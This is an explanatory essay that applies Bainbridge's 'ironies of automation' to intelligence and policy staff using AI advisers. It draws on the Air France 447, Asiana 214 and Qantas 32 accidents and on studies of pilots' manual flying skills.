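# The ironies of automation and AI support for state strategy

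## Bainbridge's argument and the work of strategic staff

The ironies of automation are the ways automating a task can add to the problems of the people left to run it, the opposite of what the designers intended. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper in the engineering journal *Automatica*. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a few operators stood by in case something went wrong. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for an influential 1980 paper on flight-deck automation.

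Strategic staff are the intelligence analysts, policy planners, and defence and foreign ministry staff who analyse, draft and coordinate for a state's decisions on security and foreign policy, which leaders then make. Governments now give these staff AI systems that summarise reporting and draft papers. Some of the systems also act as an AI adviser, meaning that they assess situations, predict or recommend while a person formally decides. Whether Bainbridge's reasoning about control-room operators applies to strategic staff depends on what that reasoning was and on what their work involves.

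### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge wrote for the engineers who design control systems. The paper deals mainly with the process industries, where temperatures, pressures and flows have to stay within bounds, but also uses examples from aircraft cockpits. Inquiries into the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania found that operators' errors had helped to cause it. Managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for systems with no operators, according to Strauch, a retired accident researcher from the US National Transportation Safety Board. Bainbridge was one of several researchers who explained why that would make things worse.

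"Ironies of Automation" defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". A control system produces an irony only when someone expected it to relieve people of a problem and it enlarged that problem instead, often while working as its designer intended. A breakdown caused by a bad part is a defect rather than an irony.

Bainbridge's core argument is that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. They automate every task they can specify, which means every task with known inputs and a known rule for getting from them to the right result. The operator keeps the tasks that designers cannot think how to automate, whether or not people are good at them or they make a sensible job together. Bainbridge called what remains "an arbitrary collection of tasks"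 and noted that designers may give little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

In an automated plant, the operator is left with two tasks, monitoring and takeover. Monitoring means watching the system's output to notice when it is wrong. Takeover means doing the task when the system has failed, is missing or cannot be trusted. Takeover is rare in a good plant and comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator must run the process in the state they know least.

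Bainbridge identified several ironies of automation. Designers who try to remove operator error introduce design errors. The more advanced the control system, the more important the operator's contribution may be. Operators lose skills they no longer use, yet they need more skill than usual when a fault occurs. They must also monitor a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they could. Monitoring is very boring but carries great responsibility. A display so clear that operators don't have to think about it may leave them knowing less about the plant. The systems that fail least may need the most spending on training.

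Bainbridge's argument covers machines that advise as well as machines that act, such as an autopilot or an automatic valve. The last part of the paper takes from another researcher, D. A. Thompson, a list of the advice a computer might give an operator: what lies behind a problem, which problems matter most, what actions are available, and how to carry them out. The list would also describe a policy paper quite well. Bainbridge worried that a person who follows such advice reacts more slowly than one who worked out the sequence of actions unaided, and gets no practice in being "intelligent". The argument can therefore still apply to strategic staff whose AI only offers opinions, though it might not carry over from industrial plants to politics.

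### What an action officer does

*Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), an article in the national-security magazine *War on the Rocks*, gives a concrete account of the action officer's job. Samuel Canter is a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon who has also worked in the White House and the intelligence community. Action officers are the staff members who handle the daily work of a national security bureaucracy. They mostly produce charts, papers and briefings, and get other offices to agree to what the papers propose.

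Canter divides a staff task into five stages. The first is the requirement, when somebody wants something done. Some requirements are annual or required by law, while others arrive by word of mouth and half-formed. In assignment, the agency decides which office will do or coordinate the work. In analysis, the officer frames the problem, breaks it into manageable parts and links the parts to products. The deliverable is the product itself, typically a paper, a proposed course of action or a brief for a decision. Implementation is the follow-through until the job is finished.

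One task that Canter received went wrong at every stage. A department's deputy head, days from leaving office, signed a memo telling staff to merge several streams of operational and intelligence reporting into a new decision-support tool by a fixed date. The memo named no points of contact, so nobody was responsible for the requirement. The task went to the wrong office several times and reached Canter weeks overdue. The proposal was new and called for original thought and scepticism, which the analysis did not supply. The deliverables depended on technical infrastructure that did not exist, and they put such a heavy reporting burden on senior executives that the executives had a reason to oppose the project. The implementation plan had rigorous metrics but no standing body to review them, and the project failed quickly and quietly.

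Of the work AI could do now, Canter is most confident about assignment. A tool given the organisation charts, the regulations and each office's terms of reference will route work faster and more accurately than a human staff officer, and will flag unusual cases for a person. For requirements, AI can start the predictable and statutory tasks on time, which agencies routinely fail to do, and can prompt an executive whose instructions are incomplete. For implementation, AI agents (systems that carry out several steps without a fresh instruction for each) can ask officers for updates and merge the replies into a status report.

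Canter is more cautious about deliverables, and expects gains once AI can reliably turn a plain instruction into a finished product. That already looks dated. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes officials boasting in June 2026 that they used the department's AI platform to generate reports to Congress. The CIA has also produced an intelligence report with AI. These cases don't show that the products were good, but they do show that an officer no longer has to write them.

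Unlike at the other stages, Canter limits AI's role in analysis more as a matter of policy than of capability. AI can frame a problem and break it into parts, but Canter calls analysis the riskiest stage to automate, citing research that AI tools can compromise critical thinking. Canter wants officers to work out the who, what, when, where and why themselves before using AI. They may then use it to analyse the problem further or, preferably, to argue against their own plan. Canter worries that staff who only copy the AI's text will be unable to explain how they reached a conclusion.

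The same stage is most of an intelligence analyst's job. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) describes the core of analysts' work as sensemaking: detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, judging between rival interpretations, deciding how confident to be, and bringing out dissent. Generative AI now produces hypotheses and summaries too, early enough in the process to affect how the analyst frames a problem. Pfaff expects the analyst to shift from "sole sensemaker" to an arbiter of what the machine has put together. This role is very close to that of the monitor Bainbridge described.

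Bainbridge observed that the problems of automatic and manual control depend on how predictable the process is. Canter, who does not discuss Bainbridge, similarly observes that automation, like bureaucracy, performs best where work is predictable and rich in data, while many strategic assignments are ambiguous and call for abstract reasoning. If machines take over the predictable work, the officer is left with the ambiguous work and remains responsible for both.

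Bainbridge's operator was left with the tasks that designers could not automate, whereas Canter wants agencies to choose what people keep, and to reserve framing and accountability for them on principle, even where a machine could produce something passable. Tasks chosen this way need not be arbitrary, and an agency that followed this advice would avoid at least the first step of Bainbridge's chain. But language models have changed what can be automated. A plant designer had to specify a task before a machine could do it, while anyone can ask a model for a threat assessment without writing down the rules for a good one. Analysis therefore does not stay with people by default, as fault diagnosis did in 1983. It stays with them only if the agency insists and officers comply even when they are facing a deadline.

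### What governments do with AI, and what they say they will do

Most public discussion of military AI concerns weapons and targeting. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish "AI on the battlefield" from "AI in the war-room". The first includes autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets, such as those Israel used in Gaza. The second concerns the earlier decision of whether to fight at all, which AI could affect in two ways. An automated defence might respond to an attack in a way that starts a war without anyone choosing to, or a decision-support system might offer predictions and recommendations to the people who make the final decision. Strategic staff would use an AI adviser only in the decision-support case. Erskine and Miller think this kind of direct use is imminent, and say that AI already contributes indirectly through intelligence collection and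 analysis.

Documented use of AI is mostly for reading and drafting. The best-documented case is StateChat, the US State Department's chat tool. The Technology Modernization Fund, the federal fund that put $18.2 million into the department's AI programme, reports in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* that the tool has reached 62,000 employees. A main use is research and drafting for diplomatic cables, the formal reports that posts send home. The department's staff wrote an average of 6,300 of them a day in 2023. The fund reports that the most common uses save 20,000 hours a week, based on users' own estimates. That averages about twenty minutes per employee, which would be consistent with many people using the tool and rather few depending on it. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, reports that in 2025, 3,700 employees began the survey behind the department's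 impact assessment and 2,706 gave usable answers. StateChat is approved for sensitive but unclassified material, so these figures exclude the most secret work.

Individual diplomats use AI for more than the official description covers. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026), an article in *The Foreign Service Journal*, describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, synthesise cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, finishing several days of work in an afternoon. In Canter's terms, the officer used AI for both analysis and deliverable, the combination Canter would slow down. This is one anecdote from a former State Department official who now works for a consultancy. Kruchoski also says that such tools are not for high-stakes use and that such informal adoption is hard to track.

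The clearest documented use of AI in making a national strategy comes from Britain. For the Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, more than 1,700 people and organisations submitted over 8,000 answers, totalling about 2.2 million words. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports that the review team used AI to analyse them and that the government refused to name the program. The supplier, a small company called Oxford Dynamics, named it the day after the review was published, and DSEI Gateway's *SME plays major role in delivering UK’s Strategic Defence Review* calls this the first use of AI in developing a UK defence strategy. The AI sorted and summarised evidence. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, said that the three reviewers alone decided on the drafting, and in a Ministry of Defence answer of December 2024 he said that people had carried out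 the "vast majority" of the review. Even so, reviewers who work from an AI summary of 2.2 million words have a monitoring problem, because they can judge the summary but cannot easily see what it left out.

Since then the British ministry has moved from a single project to a general permission. In April 2026 the Ministry of Defence (2026) told Parliament that officials may use approved AI tools, including large language models, to help draft policy and legislation, and that officials remain responsible for the result. In November Thomas (2026) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. Every official who uses these tools must therefore also monitor them, and the ministry is poorly placed to learn how well they do so.

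The CIA has gone furthest in public. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports an April 2026 speech in which the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that it had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that nobody was involved in the writing. Ellis also said that the agency plans to put AI "coworkers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. They will help to draft key judgments (the headline conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Within a decade, the agency plans to have officers manage teams of AI agents. Ellis promised that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but this is hard to reconcile with AI helping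 to draft key judgments, because that is where an analyst commits to a view.

The Pentagon has reported the largest numbers of users but the least detail about strategic use. Its platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. At a conference in September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, the department's top AI officer said that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two figures can't both be right, because the number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the platform.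 Access is very wide by either count, but neither figure shows how many users are strategic staff or what work those staff give to the platform.

The announcements go much further. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in a memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. One project, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which covers everything from strategic staff work to firing a weapon. Another, Project Grant, is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". GenAI.mil is meant to serve everyone at every level of classification. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their models on its secret and top-secret networks. *The War Department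 Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* claimed that GenAI.mil was already cutting many tasks "from months to days". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how the department would use the new tools, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) could not establish whether all eight companies yet had authorisation for those networks. In September Mazol still described the spread to secret and top-secret networks as yet to come.

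Canter's article, which appeared twelve days before Mazol spoke, gives a very different impression. Canter writes that the typical action officer at the Pentagon performs essentially the same duties as predecessors in 1996 or 1956. The two accounts measure different things. Mazol counts people who have used a platform, while Canter describes what the job consists of, and an officer who asks a model to tidy a briefing is still giving a briefing, as in 1956. Classification also explains part of the gap. Canter expects unclassified work to move ahead of classified work, because the secret networks are cut off from the outside and built differently, and a lot of strategic analysis happens on them. Together, the accounts suggest that by late 2026 AI has spread widely through reading and drafting but has only begun to reach the assessments on which leaders act. Access alone does not produce Bainbridge's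 ironies, which begin when the machine does the work.

Official incentives still push in that direction. Hegseth's memo orders a funding review for military exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. *AI Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that promotion in the State Department depend on AI literacy and the successful use of AI tools. Neither measure rewards people for staying able to do the job without the machine, the ability Bainbridge thought operators were losing. Some states are moving more slowly. As of May 2026, the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) had approved only one AI tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for all its staff.

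The claim to be tested is that AI will do to strategic staff what automation did to operators. It has several parts, each of which could be wrong independently of the others. Officials who leave framing and drafting to a machine would suffer deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that exercised it. (Bainbridge applied "deskilled" to the job itself, once it had shrunk to monitoring.) As monitors, they would be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against contrary evidence. Erskine and Miller expect this bias to grow as users credit AI systems with human capacities. The cases that came back to officials, because the system had failed or nobody trusted its answer, would be the hardest ones. Pfaff asks how the intelligence community can prevent skill deterioration and over-reliance on AI, one of the questions he says its present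 policies leave it unequipped to answer.

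## Air France 447 and what aviation accidents show

Airline pilots have been in the position of Bainbridge's operators for decades. They watch automatic systems that do most of the flying, and they take over when those systems stop. On 1 June 2009 the pilots of Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, had to take over at night above the Atlantic. Less than five minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents. Its findings closely fit Bainbridge's account of takeover, but they give much less support to the idea that automation had made good pilots forget how to fly.

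### From iced probes to the sea

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet. It carried three pilots so that they could take turns resting: a captain with almost 11,000 flying hours and two copilots with about 6,500 and 2,900. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest without giving specific instructions for crossing the belt of tropical storms ahead. The less experienced copilot was flying, and the captain implied, but never said, that this copilot would also stand in as commander. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012), a summary of the investigation in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reports that the BEA questioned this choice because the other copilot had far more experience.

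The A330 measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that take in the oncoming air. At 2:10:05 the measured speeds stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. As designed, the flight computers disconnected the autopilot and then the automatic thrust, and switched the flight controls from "normal law" to "alternate law". The switch removed the protection that keeps a pilot from pulling the nose up so far that the aircraft stalls. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and loses lift.

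The younger copilot announced that he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he responded by moving the stick from side to side, almost from stop to stop. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the older copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and noted the change to alternate law. Although he had identified the fault, neither copilot called for the written procedure for unreliable airspeed. The older copilot read out messages from the warning screen in a disorganized way, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. After 29 seconds the left-hand speed display was correct again. It showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than when the autopilot disconnected.

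At 2:10:51 the stall warning, which had sounded briefly twice at the start, came on again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The angle of attack was about 6 degrees when it came on. The copilot who was flying selected full take-off thrust and pulled the nose up again. Pilots typically learn to respond this way to a stall warning near the ground, according to Lacagnina, but at this height only pushing the nose down could have brought the aircraft back within its limits. Neither copilot mentioned the warning or the airframe shaking that accompanies an approaching stall. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. At 2:11:37 the older copilot announced that he was taking control, and the younger one took it back almost immediately without saying anything.

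The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, and within seconds the stall warning stopped. The stall had become so extreme that the measured speed fell below 60 knots, at which point the A330's computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. By then the angle was over 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. About half a minute later the younger copilot pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back on. Anyone relying on the alarm would have concluded that pushing the nose down was the mistake.

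None of the three pilots identified the stall. The engines worked throughout, and the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded. The recording ends at 2:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees up.

### Missing skill and faded skill

The BEA lists six events that led to the crash. The first is the disagreement between the speed readings, and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do, from their first movements of the stick to their failure to recognise the stall. Most of the BEA's explanation of these events concerns training, cockpit displays and organisations that had not learned from earlier incidents, so someone who read only the list would miss these causes and call the accident pilot error.

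Both copilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but not at cruising altitude, where the aircraft was close to its performance limits. They had also never trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

Deskilling is therefore the wrong word for the BEA's main finding about training, because the copilots had never been taught the skill they lacked. Never-skilling is closer. It means failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work through which beginners used to learn it. The term fits only in part, since the BEA faults the training programmes and does not blame the autopilot for the gap. Automation probably made the gap easy to overlook. The autopilot flies the cruise and normal law prevents stalls, so a copilot could fly for years without having to handle an A330 near a stall at 35,000 feet. In the six months before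 the accident the younger copilot flew 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. He also held a glider licence, so he knew how to fly by hand, but not how to fly an A330 by hand at cruising altitude.

There are also some weaker signs of faded skill. The older copilot had held a management post alongside his flying since May 2008. Before the trip to Rio he had not landed an A330 for more than two months, and he flew the outward leg to get the recent experience his licence required. The captain had qualified on an earlier Airbus, the A300, in 1990, on a course that included a simulator exercise on stalls in level flight at 33,000 feet. He was the most likely person on board to have once had the relevant skill, but he did not recognise the stall either. He may have forgotten the exercise after nineteen years. But his failure is poor evidence of that, because he walked into a cockpit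 where the aircraft was already falling fast, the displays made no sense and the one relevant alarm was about to go silent. The BEA found no convincing sign that airline training in general ensured the "building and maintenance" of the skills needed to recognise a stall, which allows for skills that were never learned as well as skills that faded.

The BEA concluded that the failure completely surprised the crew and set off a strong emotional reaction. Lacagnina notes from the investigation that surprise can explain the first sharp pull on the stick, but not why the copilot kept pulling. Bainbridge's point that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training applies here, because a crew that almost never sees the autopilot drop out has little chance to get used to it.

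The displays made the diagnosis harder. The warning screen showed no message that the speeds disagreed. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and may have led the younger copilot to think that his nose-up inputs were right. Under the unreliable-airspeed procedure, the crew would have switched it off. The A330 did not show the pilots its angle of attack, and nothing on the main display confirmed the audible stall warning. Some training material linked airframe shaking to flying too fast as well as to stalling, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The younger copilot cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes, so he may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast.

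The two copilots also worked badly together. Nobody had clearly named a commander, and regulations required no teamwork training for two copilots flying without their captain. The older copilot's instructions to descend were imprecise, but the BEA judged that they would have been enough to manage the situation in the short term if his colleague had followed them.

The BEA's conclusions about aircraft certification come closest to Bainbridge's argument. Certifiers had assumed that a crew that lost its speed readings would steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. On flight 447 the crew did not manage the first step, which made the other two impossible. Unlike the designers Bainbridge described, the certifiers had thought about what they were leaving to people, but they had not checked their assumption against what crews did. Other crews that lost their speed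 readings had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, evidently without crashing, and the airlines, the manufacturer and the regulators had not noticed. The speed probes were also known to ice up. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace that model, and the first Air France aircraft got its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. The European regulator had reviewed the icing incidents and chosen not to make the replacement compulsory.

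### The manslaughter verdict of 2026

Seventeen years after the crash, on 21 May 2026, the Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, so the verdict is not final, and the families' lawyers have warned that the case could continue for years.

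Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that prosecutors had to prove negligence and also show how it caused the crash. The lower court acquitted both companies in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown how. Their case rested on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. The appeals court accepted a longer chain of causes than the lower court had.

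If the copilots lacked a skill because their airline had not taught it, then "pilot error" describes only the last cause of the crash. The French pilots' union made much the same point when it welcomed the verdict. This matters for anyone who cites flight 447 as a story about pilots who could no longer fly. Reuters describes a gulf between the court's view and a crash report that focused mainly on the pilots. The BEA's six events do seem to focus mainly on the pilots, but its explanation for them also includes training and missed warnings.

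The verdict is limited evidence. The court had to decide who was legally at fault, whereas the BEA investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame. Neither had to decide whether automation weakens skill. Analysts Reuters consulted did not expect the ruling to change how regulators see the crash.

### Asiana 214 and Qantas 32

Dependence on automation is easier to see in the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214. On 6 July 2013 the South Korean airline's Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, in good visibility, and three of the 291 passengers died. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend without it. The pilot at the controls had 9,684 flight hours but was still training on the 777. Outside a simulator, he had never flown a visual approach without that guidance.

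According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), the aircraft was too high, and the pilot chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. He had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode where it no longer controlled speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed, and the pilot believed that the automatic throttle was "always working". When the stall warning came on, the aircraft had slowed to 103 knots, against a target of 137. The crew tried to abandon the landing from below 100 feet, too late to climb away.

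The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists reliance on automation as one of four reasons the crew failed to watch the speed, along with expectancy, workload and fatigue. The NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*, trace this reliance to the airline, whose policy was to use automation as much as possible and whose pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The slides describe the pilot as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often, on ordinary flights as well as in training.

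The link between automation and missing practice is largely an inference for flight 447, but investigators drew it themselves for Asiana 214. They did not attribute the whole accident to it. Other Asiana pilots misunderstood the throttle in the same way, and Boeing's manuals described it poorly. Nothing on the aircraft had broken, so the crash was first a failure of monitoring and then a failure of takeover. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said that designers trying to compensate for unreliable people had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types". Bainbridge had made almost the same point thirty years earlier.

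Pilots can also take over from automation successfully. On 4 November 2010 an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, about four minutes after it left Singapore. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013), fragments went through the left wing, opened a fuel leak, cut wiring and damaged the hydraulic and electrical systems. The automatic thrust stopped working, and when the captain saw that it had not reduced power as expected, he reduced it by hand. As on flight 447, the flight controls dropped out of normal law. Many failure messages appeared on the warning screen.

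The crew discussed whether to return at once, climb or stay where they were. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they chose to circle near the airport while they worked through the messages, which they told air traffic control would take about half an hour. They kept reconsidering that decision as they checked the fuel. The cockpit held five pilots, including one relief pilot and two who were there for training and checking, and the extra pilots took on jobs such as working out the landing distance.

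That calculation is a small example of how to treat a machine's advice. The pilots first entered the A380's maximum landing weight, and the program gave no result, which meant that the runway was too short. When they entered the true weight, which was 41 tonnes greater, the program calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare, although a heavier aircraft should need more runway. Below the maximum weight, the program added its safety margin once for each of the nine failed systems, but above that weight it added the margin only once. Airbus later calculated that the aircraft could have stopped with some 1,700 metres left under maximum braking. The first answer was wrong and the second was much too pessimistic, but the crew got a usable result because they questioned the first one, and they landed safely.

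The ATSB thought that the Qantas 32 captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way without the spare pilots, though they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. The bigger difference from flight 447 was the situation. The Qantas crew had time, a stable aircraft and a screen listing procedures that matched the damage. The Air France crew had no message that named their fault, and their aircraft was outside its safe limits in less than a minute. Qantas 32 is good evidence that people can take over from a badly damaged system when they have time and usable information, but much weaker evidence that they could do so without either.

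### Flying became safer as automation spread

Anyone who uses these accidents to argue against automation must account for the safety record. Hart criticised the Asiana crew's over-reliance on automation but also said that "automation has made aviation safer", Airport Technology reported. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) groups Western-built passenger and cargo jets into four generations by technology and gives the ten-year average fatal accident rate for each.

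| Generation | In service from | Typical automation | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computer-controlled flight with stall protection | 0.04 |

Airbus calculated the first two rates in about 1981 and 2008, the last time it did so before those aircraft became rare. The other two rates cover the ten years to 2025. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of better aircraft from that of other improvements over the same years. Airlines improved their training, regulators improved their rules and crews learned to work together more systematically, and Airbus credits all of these changes along with the technology. Airbus also has an interest in the result,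 because its aircraft made 79% of all fourth-generation flights in 2025.

The comparison between generations three and four is better, because both rates cover the same ten years. The more automated aircraft had fewer than a third as many fatal accidents per flight. The two groups also differ in age, and perhaps in who flies them and where, so the gap may not be due to automation alone. Airbus leaves out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Including it would still leave a large gap.

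IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts more flights than Airbus does and also finds that fatal accidents have become rarer, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

The figures for loss of control in flight, the type of accident that destroyed flight 447, are the hardest for a critic of automation to answer. The A330 is a fourth-generation aircraft, with stall protection meant to prevent such accidents. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91% lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation aircraft, and counts none on fourth-generation aircraft in the last decade. If automation were steadily eroding pilots' ability to take over, one would expect these accidents to become more common on the most automated aircraft.

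This record shows that automating the cockpit did not make flying more dangerous overall, and Bainbridge did not claim that it did. An airline can have far fewer accidents and still have crews who are badly prepared for the few emergencies that remain. Flight 447 is an example, because the stall protection that worked on ordinary days disappeared when the probes iced up.

But the record weakens a stronger reading of Bainbridge, that the loss of skill would eventually cancel the gains from automation. This has not happened in aviation. One explanation is that the automation now fails so rarely that lost skill hardly ever matters. Another is that the industry corrected the problem, since the crash led regulators to change pilot training and the rules for airspeed sensors. Accident rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the second would support Bainbridge's point about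 training.

### What one accident can prove

A single accident can show that something is possible or overturn an assumption. Flight 447 showed that three licensed pilots with more than 20,000 flying hours between them could lose an aircraft with working engines and controls after a fault disturbed their speed readings for about a minute. It also overturned the assumption that crews would steady the aircraft before diagnosing the fault.

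The crash of Air France 447 cannot show how often this happens, because investigators write hundreds of pages about a crash and very little about crews who lose their airspeed readings, hold the nose level and land safely. It also cannot show what the same copilots would have done if they had practised flying by hand at 35,000 feet every few months. Experiments that compare pilots with more and less recent practice are a better way to find that out. Adding Asiana 214 does not settle the question, because that crew was watching a working system that it misunderstood, while flight 447's crew was flying without one.

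A parallel with strategic staff and an AI adviser would therefore have to rest on the particular features of the case. These are the ones that did the damage on flight 447, or that let investigators establish what had gone wrong:

1. Automation did the routine work so well that the people beside it got almost no practice in the exact task that came back to them.
2. The task came back without warning, at a moment that nobody on the crew had chosen.
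3. One fault took away both the automation and the information that the crew needed in order to replace it. The iced probes disabled the autopilot and the speed displays together.
4. There was very little time. The crew could not circle for half an hour and think, as the crew of Qantas 32 did.
5. The main alarm was misleading. It went silent when the danger was greatest and came back when the copilot did the right thing.
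6. The organisations that could have taught the missing skill already knew about the hazard.
7. A correct response existed and was in the manual, so the BEA could compare what the crew did with what would have worked. Without that standard, nobody could say with much confidence that the crew had lacked a skill, as opposed to having made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

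## What happens to skill when a machine does the routine work

Researchers study what automation does to skill by testing how well people who work with a machine perform without it. They have tested pilots, doctors, programmers and volunteers doing fractions. No published study appears to have done the same for intelligence analysts, diplomats, policy planners or other civil servants, so any conclusions about strategic staff are inferences from these other groups.

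### Why a skill needs use

Bainbridge treated an operator's manual skill and knowledge separately because they fade for different reasons. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with very few actions, and the output settles quickly, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshoot and correct. Disuse does most harm to the fine adjustments (how far to turn a control, and when), so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic plant may handle it like a novice. If the output then starts to swing, the veteran will find it hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or the last adjustment was clumsy.

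People retrieve what they know efficiently only if they retrieve it often. Bainbridge's example is a school subject you once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. People also build working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this, because trainees who get the theory without the exercises have no experience to connect it to, so they will not understand much of it or remember it when they need it.

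The point about retrieval concerns people who once had the skill, so it predicts deskilling, while the point about feedback concerns people who are still learning, so it predicts never-skilling. To show deskilling, a researcher has to compare experts with their own earlier performance, whereas showing never-skilling requires comparing beginners who learned with and without the machine. Experiments on beginners are much easier to run, because a beginner can learn something new in an hour and an expert may take years to forget.

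### Pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator, taking the automation away piece by piece. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots flew fairly well by hand. On arrivals without the autopilot or flight director, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 tests. They strayed from the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 15% of tests, compared with 8% with everything switched on. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. They sometimes had more trouble with partial automation than with none. When they broke off a landing and climbed away by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle still on, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 when those were also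 off.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that stores the route, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do and none still practised. All but one could still tune a beacon, but seven misplaced the point where a pilot must either land or climb away, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three went below the published minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The others mostly remembered how to work the equipment but lost their place in the procedure.

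Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots faulty instruments, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces such faults. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not check it against the other instruments. Five of the 16 did not look at the spare altimeters when their own went wrong, and all five left their assigned altitude. In the last test the researchers made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false, a fault much like the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off four or more times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the copilot flying 447. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

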